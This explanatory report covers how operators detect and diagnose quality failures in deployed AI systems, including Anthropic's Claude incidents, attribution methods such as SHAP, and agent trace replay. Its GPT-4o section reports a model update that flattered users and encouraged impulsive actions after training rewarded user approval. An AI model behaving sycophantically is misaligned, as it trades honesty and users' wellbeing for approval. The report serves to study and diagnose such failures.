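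Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. Engineers rolled back the faulty configuration on 2 September. On 4 September they corrected the routing and rolled back the token-selection code for the model Haiku 3.5. Further user reports led them to roll back the same code for Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled the code back there as a precaution. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly slower.

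*Model output quality* (2025), posted on Anthropic's status page, credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs. Its notice of 9 September listed only two faults, whose dates and models match the routing error and the compiler bug. It left out the stray characters, although a week earlier engineers had rolled back the change that caused them.

### Detecting a fault in 0.8% of requests

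A fault this small can go unnoticed in an overall success rate. Anthropic did not publish how often misrouted requests failed, so suppose that 80% of answers normally succeed but only 60% of misrouted ones do. If misrouting affects 0.8% of requests, overall success falls by 0.8% of 20 points, or 0.16 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to detect a difference between two models. The same reasoning works for two periods of live traffic. With independent requests and yes-or-no outcomes, the number needed in each period is:

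n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the fault. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

| Requests compared | Success before | Success after | Requests needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with 0.8% misrouted | 80% | 79.84% | about 984,000 |
| All, with 16% misrouted | 80% | 76.8% | about 2,600 |
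| Only the affected group | 80% | 60% | 79 |

A person or an automatic check has to judge whether each of these answers is a success. Two people could grade 79 answers in an afternoon, but a million is too many to grade by hand. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 9,900 requests would contain 79 misrouted ones. If the effect were smaller, with misrouting lowering success only to 75%, the misrouted group would need about 1,100 graded answers and the total almost 16 million.

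The figure of 79 applies only if the operator already suspects the type of server. An operator who tests 1,000 slices has to guard against chance findings, for example by dividing the 5% false-alarm risk by 1,000. That raises the requirement to about 240 answers per slice, which is still a modest number for the affected slice. A bigger obstacle is that the logs may not record the type of server.

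With sticky routing, several bad answers from one conversation are not independent evidence. Miller measured the effect of such grouping on a reading test with several questions per passage, and accounting for it made the standard error, a measure of random variation, about three times as large. An effect of that size in live traffic would multiply the required sample by about nine, to roughly 700 answers. Sampling one answer per conversation avoids the problem.

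### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next decline came from changes to Claude Code and related products, while the underlying models stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes. The first was a deliberate change to the "effort" setting, which controls how much reasoning Claude writes out before it acts. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium. A dialog in the program explained the change, but most users stayed on the new default.

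Complaints soon followed, and one user tried to find the cause from outside. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, had Claude analyse 6,852 of the user's own session files. Claude read 6.6 files per edit between late January and mid-February, but only 2.0 by mid-March. The analysis attributed the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because complaints began on 8 March, the day the share of hidden reasoning passed 50%.

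Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disagreed, writing on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. The user's weekly figures also fit the theory poorly, because reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, before Anthropic hid any reasoning or lowered the default effort. On 9 February, Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how long to think. This could explain some of the fall, though Anthropic did not list it among the causes.

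The user's work had also changed. According to the analysis, requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, as the user went from a few parallel sessions to ten or more across many projects. A different mix of tasks could lower the number of reads per edit without any change in the model, the same effect as in Zhou and colleagues' data-centre example. The analysis documents a real change in one person's sessions but doesn't establish its cause.

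On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a second fault. A server keeps a temporary copy, or cache, of a recent conversation so that it doesn't have to process all the text again. The copy expires after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once from conversations idle that long, to make resuming them faster and cheaper. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude carried on with the task but no longer had the reasons for its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

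*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by mid-April outsiders mainly blamed either the lower default effort setting or a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied reducing quality to cope with demand. The article included a complaint from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy, which the lower default could not explain. Sorting complaints by effort setting would have shown that something else was wrong, if enough people who had raised the setting reported problems.

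Engineers had trouble reproducing the caching bug because an internal experiment and a separate display change both suppressed it in many of their tests. Many employees also used a different version of the program from the public one. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code review, as well as several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released a fix on 10 April.

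Afterwards, Anthropic gave its newer model, Opus 4.7, the faulty code changes and the related code to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the changes contained a bug, and it did not report how many false alarms the model raises on sound code.

Anthropic made the last change on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. It added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. The line limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the line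 on 20 April.

A small test can easily miss a drop of that size. The smallest difference that a test can reliably distinguish from noise is its minimum detectable effect, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates with Miller's figures. In Miller's example, a test with 198 questions and one answer per question can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points. Collecting ten answers per question lowers that threshold to 7.5 points. Under somewhat more favourable assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. Anthropic did not publish the size of its tests or how many of the broader ones showed no drop, so chance may have contributed to the 3% result. The agreement between two models makes that less likely, though both may have answered the same questions.

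Anthropic's account dates the reversal of the lower effort setting to 7 April, but the release notes show that it happened in two steps. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists the higher default on that day for business customers and people who pay by use. Individual subscribers on the older models got it in the week of 20 April, according to an Anthropic release summary. Anyone checking for recovery after 7 April would have needed to look at these groups separately.

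Many users remained angry after the full explanation appeared on 23 April. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some accused the company of pretending for weeks that nothing was wrong. Anthropic replied that it had documented the specific technical causes in full.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's case moved faster because the company decided within days that an update to its GPT-4o model had gone wrong. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. "Sycophancy" is the usual name for this tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

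OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed only too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that removes the changes one by one, so the explanation is plausible but less well supported than Anthropic's finding about the prompt line.

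Before the release, the standard tests looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

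The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched early use, internal signals and user feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous model. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

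A year later, OpenAI used a simple breakdown to trace a different unwanted habit in its models, which had begun to mention goblins and other creatures unusually often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT's output. This pattern led investigators to the training score for this personality, which tended to favour answers with creature words.

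The breakdown worked because a computer can count a word without judging the quality of an answer. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this did not end the problem, because the overuse had spread during training to answers without that personality. GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did with the personality turned off. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool not to mention them.

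### Which breakdowns would have exposed the faults

Each fault at Anthropic would have been easier to see with the right comparison, but an ordinary dashboard may lack several of the attributes those comparisons need.

| Fault | Most useful comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Type of server | Graded answers |
| Stray characters | Type of chip | Share of answers with unexpected characters |
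| Compiler bug | Model, chip and batch size together | Repeated runs of the same prompts |
| Lower default effort | Same users before and after the change | Graded results |
| Discarded reasoning | Sessions with and without an hour's pause | Failed use of the cache |
| Brevity instruction | Prompt with and without the line | Graded results on identical tasks |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | None, with the measures OpenAI was using | A separate test for sycophancy |

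The stray characters would have been the easiest to find, because a simple program can detect Thai script in an answer to an English question. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. The bug that discarded reasoning could also have been detected without judging the quality of answers. After a long pause, a session should fail to use its cached copy once, but the bug made it fail repeatedly. A chart of these failures by time since the last long pause would probably have shown the pattern within days, if someone had recorded that time.

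Comparing results at high and medium effort could mislead, because people may choose high effort for their hardest tasks, which would make it look worse. Tracking users who never changed the effort setting avoids much of this problem. Isolating the compiler bug requires breaking down the data by a combination of attributes, and even the right combination would show only an intermittent fault that could vanish when engineers turned on debugging tools.

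A breakdown of live traffic by product might have shown Claude Code getting worse after 16 April while direct use of the models held steady. The breakdown could not have identified the brevity line as a cause, because the line was introduced alongside a new model and other prompt changes. Engineers had to remove the line and repeat the same tasks to see its effect.

OpenAI had already made the most relevant comparison for GPT-4o, between users of the new version and users of the old one. The new version scored better because OpenAI measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. Breaking down the results by country, age or subject might have shown that some groups liked the update less, but it could not have revealed harm to people who enjoyed the answers.

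## Attributing a failure to the model's inputs

Once a drill-down view has led an operator to the requests that went wrong, the next question is often which of the inputs in those requests is responsible. An attribution divides an output, an error or a change among the inputs or parts that contributed to it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how long operations will last. Its features, meaning its inputs, include the type of procedure and the operating room. Attribution tools can answer three different questions about this model:

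| Question | What the tool divides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model predict 110 minutes? | The difference between this prediction and a typical one | The model and its inputs |
| Why was the prediction 20 minutes off? | The loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is | The true duration as well |
| Why are predictions worse this year than last? | The change in average loss between the two periods | True durations from both periods and, for most methods, assumptions about cause and effect |

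A tool that explains a model's output doesn't compare that output with the truth, so the explanation can look equally sensible whether the output is right or wrong. An operator investigating a failure therefore usually needs to attribute the error or the change, rather than the output itself, to the model's inputs.

### The Shapley value

Many attribution tools use Shapley values, the rule from game theory that Zhou and colleagues applied to success rates. Start with every feature hidden from the model, reveal the features one at a time, and record how much the prediction or the loss changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. As a formula:

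φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i. Here d is the number of features, and v(S) is the prediction or the loss when the model receives only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the d features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For example, suppose the hospital's model predicts how long an operation will last by starting from 100 minutes, adding 30 for a complex procedure and subtracting 20 for room 6, which surgeons mostly use for short operations. A complex operation lasts 130 minutes in room 13, for which the model makes no adjustment, but the record wrongly says room 6. The loss is the squared error, and a hidden feature adds nothing to the prediction.

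| Features revealed | Prediction | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 900 |
| Procedure only | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| Room only | 80 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Both | 110 | 20 | 400 |

If the procedure is added first, it lowers the loss by 900, and the room then raises it by 400. If the room is added first, it raises the loss by 1,600, and the procedure then lowers it by 2,100. The average effects are −1,500 for the procedure and +1,000 for the room. They sum to −500, the difference between the loss with both features and the loss with neither.

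The attributions for the prediction are +30 minutes for the procedure and −20 minutes for the room. These figures don't suggest a fault, because the model also subtracts 20 minutes when an operation really takes place in room 6. The loss attribution reveals the wrong label because it uses the true duration.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) explains why Shapley values are a popular choice. Among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties: they sum to the total being explained, they are zero for a feature with no effect, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

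These properties don't specify what it means to hide a feature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight variants. Some replace a hidden feature with a fixed value, some with values from randomly chosen records, and some with values from records that resemble the current case. The last approach partly reflects correlations in the data instead of the model's behaviour, so it can credit a feature that only tends to occur with the important one. Two correct calculations can therefore point an operator to different inputs.

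The calculation is also slow, because d features form 2ᵈ sets. Many tools try only a sample of the sets, so their results are approximate and vary slightly from run to run. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast, exact method for models built from decision trees, a common choice for data in tables.

### Monitoring a hospital model

Lundberg and colleagues built SHAP monitoring plots. SHAP ("SHapley Additive exPlanations") is their name for Shapley values applied to a model's features. Each plot follows one feature over time and shows how much it adds to the loss of each prediction. Values below zero mean the feature makes predictions more accurate, and values above zero mean it makes them less accurate.

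The researchers tested the plots on 147,000 procedures from two hospitals over four years. They trained a model on the first year of data to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, then ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a typical data-processing bug.

The overall loss did not show the swap. It had risen at the end of the training year, as expected, and had short spikes that were hard to tell from noise. In the plot for room 6, however, the values moved clearly from negative to positive when the labels changed. The swap substantially harmed the affected predictions, but the two rooms handled only a small fraction of all procedures.

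Input monitors could also have missed the bug, because swapping the names of two equally busy rooms would not change the number of procedures recorded for each. An ordinary chart of each room's loss would probably have revealed the swap, but the researchers did not report that comparison. A SHAP plot does have one advantage over such a chart, because it is meant to separate the effect of the room from that of other features, such as a run of difficult operations there.

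The plots also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed. The feature for general anaesthesia caused a spike in the loss soon after the simulated deployment began. The spike came from procedures at one hospital where the anaesthesia type field was blank. The records system normally filled in "general anesthesia" when staff completed a certain note, but a temporary configuration problem had stopped this.

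In another plot, the feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, gradually went from improving the model's predictions to worsening them. The records were correct this time, but the procedure had become faster after one of the hospitals introduced a new type of catheter, improved another and brought in specialised staff.

All three plots showed a feature that had started to raise the loss, but each problem needed a different repair. An operator would have to correct the room labels, fix the link in the records system, or retrain the model on recent heart procedures. The attribution identified the feature to investigate, but people had to find out the cause from the hospital.

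The experiment does not show how much of a problem false alarms would be. The model had 2,185 features, so an operator who watched every plot would see some jump by chance, just as some slices would stand out by chance in a search through thousands. The paper gives no false alarm rate, and the researchers knew when and where they had made the swap.

Like slice discovery, loss attributions require the true outcome, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. For such cases, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring the attributions of the predictions instead. In one example, two features become correlated while their individual distributions stay the same, so tests that check one feature at a time miss the change. The Shapley values shift because the variant used to calculate them accounts for correlations,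 which not all variants do. A shift in attributions doesn't establish that the predictions have become less accurate.

### Dividing a drop in performance

When a model's average performance falls between two periods, its inputs may have changed, or the same inputs may now lead to different outcomes. The first change is called covariate shift and the second concept shift or outcome shift. Suppose the hospital counts a prediction as wrong if it misses by more than half an hour:

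| | Share of operations before | Share after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Emergency | 20% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 14% | 22% |

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in error rate in two steps. If the error rate rises from 14% to 22%, the first step applies the old error rate for each operation to the new mix of operations. This gives 18%, so the change in mix accounts for 4 of the 8 percentage points. The second step replaces the old error rates with the new ones, which adds the other 4. The paper's tool, SHIFT, then searches for subgroups with especially large losses and for the variables behind them. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum change to report before the search.

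The order of the steps affects the answer. If the error rates change first, they add only 2 points, because emergencies are still rare, and the new mix then adds 6. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, attributes 5 points to the new mix and 3 to the changed error rates.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) extends this calculation to many variables. The method treats the way each variable depends on its direct causes as a separate mechanism. For every combination of mechanisms, it estimates what the loss would be if only those had changed. Most combinations have no real data, so the method reweights old records to imitate the missing data, using weights from classifiers trained to tell old records from new ones.

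Zhang and colleagues build on *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which divides a change in the data among causal mechanisms. They instead divide the change in the model's loss, because a small change in the data can harm a particular model much more than a large one.

The method relies on three assumptions:

- Someone knows which variables directly influence which others, and the data include all of them.
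- The mechanisms change independently of one another.
- Values that occur in the new data could also have occurred in the old data.

The correct attribution depends on the direction of cause and effect, even when the figures are the same. Zhang and colleagues show this with two cases that have an identical rise in loss but different correct attributions. In the first, the input causes the outcome and the distribution of the input changes. In the second, the outcome causes the input and the distribution of the outcome changes. An investigator generally can't tell from the data alone which case applies.

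Influenza, for example, causes fever. During an outbreak more people have influenza, but the chance that an infected person has a fever may stay the same. If a user specifies instead that fever causes influenza, the method could produce the misleading result that the relation between the two has changed. When the researchers reversed the causal direction in a test, the method attributed part of the change to each mechanism.

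The requirement about old and new values is a problem for many software faults. If a field goes blank for the first time, no old record can stand in for the new ones. Like a drill-down, the method can also mislead if the data leave out a relevant variable.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on hospital data from the Midwestern United States to predict deaths in intensive care, then applied it to data from the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data to create a known shift in age. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on the 250 available Southern records, with or without the original data. The result shows that an attribution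 can lead to a useful repair, but the test used an artificial age shift and compared two regions rather than one deployed model at two different times.

A simpler method checks only whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. One version trains a separate model on each period and tests it on the other. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) points out that even if only the inputs have changed, each model makes mistakes on cases unlike those it learned from, and these mistakes look like a changed relation.

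The paper instead pools the records and measures how well the inputs predict which period a record comes from, then how much adding the outcome improves that prediction. Any improvement indicates that the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed. In a comparison of ten measures, this one and a related estimator separated the two kinds of shift perfectly, scoring 1.0, while the others scored between 0 and 0.90.

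Even with a perfect separation, an operator could not tell whether the world or the records had changed. Swapping rooms 6 and 13 in the records changed the relation between the recorded room and the duration, although nothing had changed in the operating rooms.

### Do attributions help people diagnose a fault?

The argument for showing attributions to operators has four premises:

1. The attribution is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computes.
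2. The inputs it highlights point to the cause of the failure.
3. The reader understands it.
4. The reader makes a better decision because of it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built faulty image models to test whether explanations are faithful and linked to the causes of failure. They applied 15 attribution methods, which produce heat maps of the parts of an image that contributed to the output. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition models. The testers saw dog photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

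| Fault | Heat maps | Testers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods |
| Misleading backgrounds in training | Emphasised the background | Median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | Looked much the same as with correct labels | Median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 |
| Weights accidentally reset | Barely changed for some methods | Clear rejection |
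| Images unlike the training data | Sometimes resembled those from a suitable model | Clear rejection |

Some of the methods failed the test of faithfulness. Guided Backpropagation and other methods that modify the usual backward calculation through the network still produced similar heat maps after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random ones. An operator using such a method could therefore see a normal-looking explanation even when the model is broken.

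Whether faithful heat maps pointed to the cause depended on the fault. To test misleading backgrounds, the researchers placed every bird in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and the heat maps correctly highlighted the background. To test wrong labels, they flipped 10% of the training labels. A heat map shows which parts of the image the model relies on, and these can stay the same when the label is wrong.

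The testers relied mainly on the predictions. They rejected three of the faulty models because they saw that the breed names were wrong. The heat maps exposed only one fault well, the misleading backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but they were unsure what to conclude, and some still recommended the model.

Of the user studies in this section, this one comes closest to an operator's situation, because the testers had to decide whether the model itself was defective. But they decided before a sale, not during an incident. All of them saw heat maps, so the study cannot show how well they would have done without any. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might depend more on explanations in a field where they can't spot wrong answers themselves.

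### Whether readers understand attributions

People find Shapley values natural in very simple cases. Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to divide the blame for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache, and the consensus matched the Shapley values in all 12 scenarios. But the models that produced the scores used only two features, and the participants could understand exactly how each score was produced.

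The volume of explanations is a practical problem for people on duty. In *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery*, Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 170,000 incident reports at a business software company to choose which of 30 teams should handle each one. They concluded that engineers could not study a separate explanation for every prediction. Their method instead groups reports that share an explanation and describes each group, for example as weekend reports that don't mention the programming language Java. They called their results preliminary. Engineers would use the triage model's advice, and the explanations would show them why the model chose a team, but not why the reported system failed.

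The format of an explanation can matter as much as its content. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), three experienced engineers rated reports from a model that judges how worn a cutting tool is. They saw 100 cases in three formats without knowing which method had produced each report. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence in making a replacement decision at 2.98 with a plain list of feature values, 3.58 with a fixed template that grouped the evidence, and 3.92 with a report written by a language model. Most of the improvement therefore came from organising the evidence.

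These engineers were also using a model's advice. The study measured their confidence, not the quality of their decisions, and the two can differ. With the same vibration data, the underlying model scored 98% on tools it had partly seen in training but 56% on a new tool. A well-organised report would be equally readable whether the judgement in it was right or wrong.

### Whether attributions improve decisions

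In the largest trial here with professionals, explanations made reviewers more confident, but their decisions were no better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 reviews of cases such as financial transactions and loan applications. Reviewers always saw the model's risk score and, in random order, either an explanation from one of the eight Shapley variants or no explanation.

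None of the variants changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from any one variant. Three variants raised the odds of greater confidence by about half. Unwarranted confidence is dangerous when a model is failing, and these reviewers were much less accurate when the model's score was far off.

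The trial also tested whether technical measures of an explanation's quality predict its value to readers. One common measure removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Neither this measure nor the other standard ones predicted greater clarity or confidence, so a team can't rely on these measures alone to choose an explanation for its analysts.

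*ContextBuddy* appears to report a more favourable result. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built this assistant to select the most relevant information for checking a security alert. They tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions:

| | All information | Only the assistant's selection | Free switching between the two |
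|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

The gain in accuracy with the assistant's selection was statistically significant, but it does not show that SHAP explanations help. Participants reported using explanations about equally in all three conditions, so the improvement must have come mainly from having less to read. The gain is also based on few answers. The percentages correspond to 34 and 45 correct out of 52, and seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from one type of difficult alert, a false alarm that nobody recognised when all the information was displayed.

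Participants always did the free-switching condition last, so tiredness may have contributed to its poor result. They reviewed individual alerts, as users of a model's advice would, and none had to find out why a detection system had started to fail. Singh and colleagues plan further studies with professional security analysts.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports a trial in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts with four styles of explanation, four alerts per style. The trial can show which style works best, but not whether any of them is better than no explanation, because it had no condition without explanations.

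Part of the difficulty may be that attributions rarely suggest what to do. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports how nine doctors and five teachers said they would use an AI system's recommendations. It identifies 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people might take with them, from asking a colleague to checking a patient's record. One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables a model had used, could think only of a change in attitude: "I would trust the application more." An operator who sees that room 6 is raising the loss can take a more concrete step by comparing the recorded room with the real one for a few recent operations.

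## Explaining failures of language models and agents

The hospital's model returned a single number, so a tool could divide its error among a few labelled inputs. A language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, each generated from the prompt and the tokens before it. An attribution tool can divide the probability of one token among the words before it, but the operator has to know which token to examine, and many of the words that receive credit will be ones the model wrote.

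An agent adds a second loop around the first. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how the surrounding program reads the model's output as an action, carries it out with a tool and adds the result to the model's next input. One of their examples is a customer support agent that can look up orders, check refund rules, issue credits and pass a case to a person. Suppose a company divides this work among several agents, and together they wrongly refuse a refund:

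| Step | Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Customer's message about the late order A173 | "Find the delivery record" |
| 2 | Lookup | The message and the planner's request | Looks up order A137, which arrived on time |
| 3 | Policy | The delivery record and the refund rules | "No refund is due" |
| 4 | Checker | The message, the record and the decision | "Approved" |
| 5 | Writer | The approved decision | A polite refusal |

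An attribution for the policy agent's decision would probably highlight the words "arrived on time". That would correctly describe what the model relied on, but the mistake happened one step earlier, when the lookup agent swapped two digits. To find it, an operator needs a trace, which is the recorded sequence of inputs, model outputs and tool calls in one run. The operator also needs a way to test what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

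### Traces and replay

Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the full input that the program assembled for the model, the model's output, the action the program read from it, the tool's result, any retries or guardrail decisions, and changes to the stored state. Logs that keep only what each agent wrote are much less useful. In the refund example, such a log would show a lookup of order A137 and a sensible decision based on it, but not that the customer had written A173.

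In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing inputs matter when diagnosing agent failures. They first examined 184 failures from an older benchmark that records only outputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably identify the responsible step in at least 21% of them. They then built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They recorded every request and response using software placed between the agents and the language model, without changing the agents.

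An AI agent searching these complete traces found the responsible step in 30% of cases. That fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. Complete traces also contain customers' messages, so they raise the same privacy problem that slowed Anthropic's engineers.

Replay means running a system again from a recorded point. An operator could restore the state before step 2, put in the correct order number and let the later steps run. If the customer now gets the refund, correcting the number was enough to prevent the failure. This test is only fair if everything else stays the same, and Hydari and Iqbal list what can vary:

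| Source of variation | What to keep the same |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Model, input, sampling settings and state of the random-number generator |
| The servers running the model | Model version, numerical routines, precision and batching |
| The assembled input | Retrieved documents, memory, available tools and policies |
| Turning output into an action | Parsing and validation rules, and timing |
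| Tools and the outside world | Recorded results, snapshots or simulated tools |

Simulated tools also protect customers, because replaying a run with the real tools could issue a credit a second time. Recorded tool results cover only the calls that the original run made. Once the operator corrects the order number to A173, the recording contains no lookup result for that order, so the replay also needs a snapshot of the order database.

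If replay is impossible, an operator can compare the failed run with a successful run of a similar task and look for the first action that differs. Hydari and Iqbal advise separating differences in wording from differences in action. Two differently worded refusals can have the same effect, while two database queries can look almost identical even though one selects only active accounts and the other also includes pending ones.

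A single trace can't show how often a failure happens. After finding the swapped digits, the operator can use a simple program to count all recent traces where the agent looked up an order number that wasn't in the customer's message, as OpenAI counted the word "goblin". Failures that are harder to detect, like a misread policy, require people or a language model to sort the traces, and an operator should check a sample of the results by hand.

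### Why the same prompt may not fail twice

Before building a replay, most operators would simply send the same prompt again. This often fails to reproduce the problem, because the model usually picks its tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

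In an example with four possible tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that the most likely token has a probability of 45% at a temperature of 2, 64% at 1 and 87% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, software normally takes the most likely token every time instead of drawing at random.

Even then, the output can change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different tokens depending on whether a server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. The reason is rounding:

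1. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds to 1,001.
2. Processors split long sums into parts, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the split depends on the size of the batch.
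3. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this varying load as the main reason for differing outputs.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one comes first. Every later token then follows from a different text.

In an agent, one changed token can lead to a different tool call. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites findings that batch size, numerical precision and the number and type of processors change the accuracy of reasoning models at temperature zero. Anthropic's compiler bug also depended on batch size, so a failure that comes and goes with server load can come from either ordinary rounding or a real fault.

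Operators who run a model on their own servers can remove this variation with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's version gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of a small model, but processed about 61.5% fewer tokens per second. A later version for SGLang, a program for serving language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *LLM-42* describes a method with less overhead for mixed traffic, in which the server checks and, if necessary, redoes only the outputs that must be repeatable.

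A server that gives repeatable outputs can reproduce a failure exactly only if it also handled the original request. If the operator switches to one after the incident, future runs will be repeatable, but they may repeat a good answer instead of the failure.

Customers of a hosted model usually can't control batching at all. They can instead send the same request many times and measure how often it fails. If each run fails independently with probability p, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is:

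n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of reproducing a failure at least once, an operator needs 29 runs if it happens in 10% of runs and 149 if it happens in 2%. The same numbers apply after a repair. For example, 149 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. The operator should spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, since batches at night may be smaller than they were during the incident.

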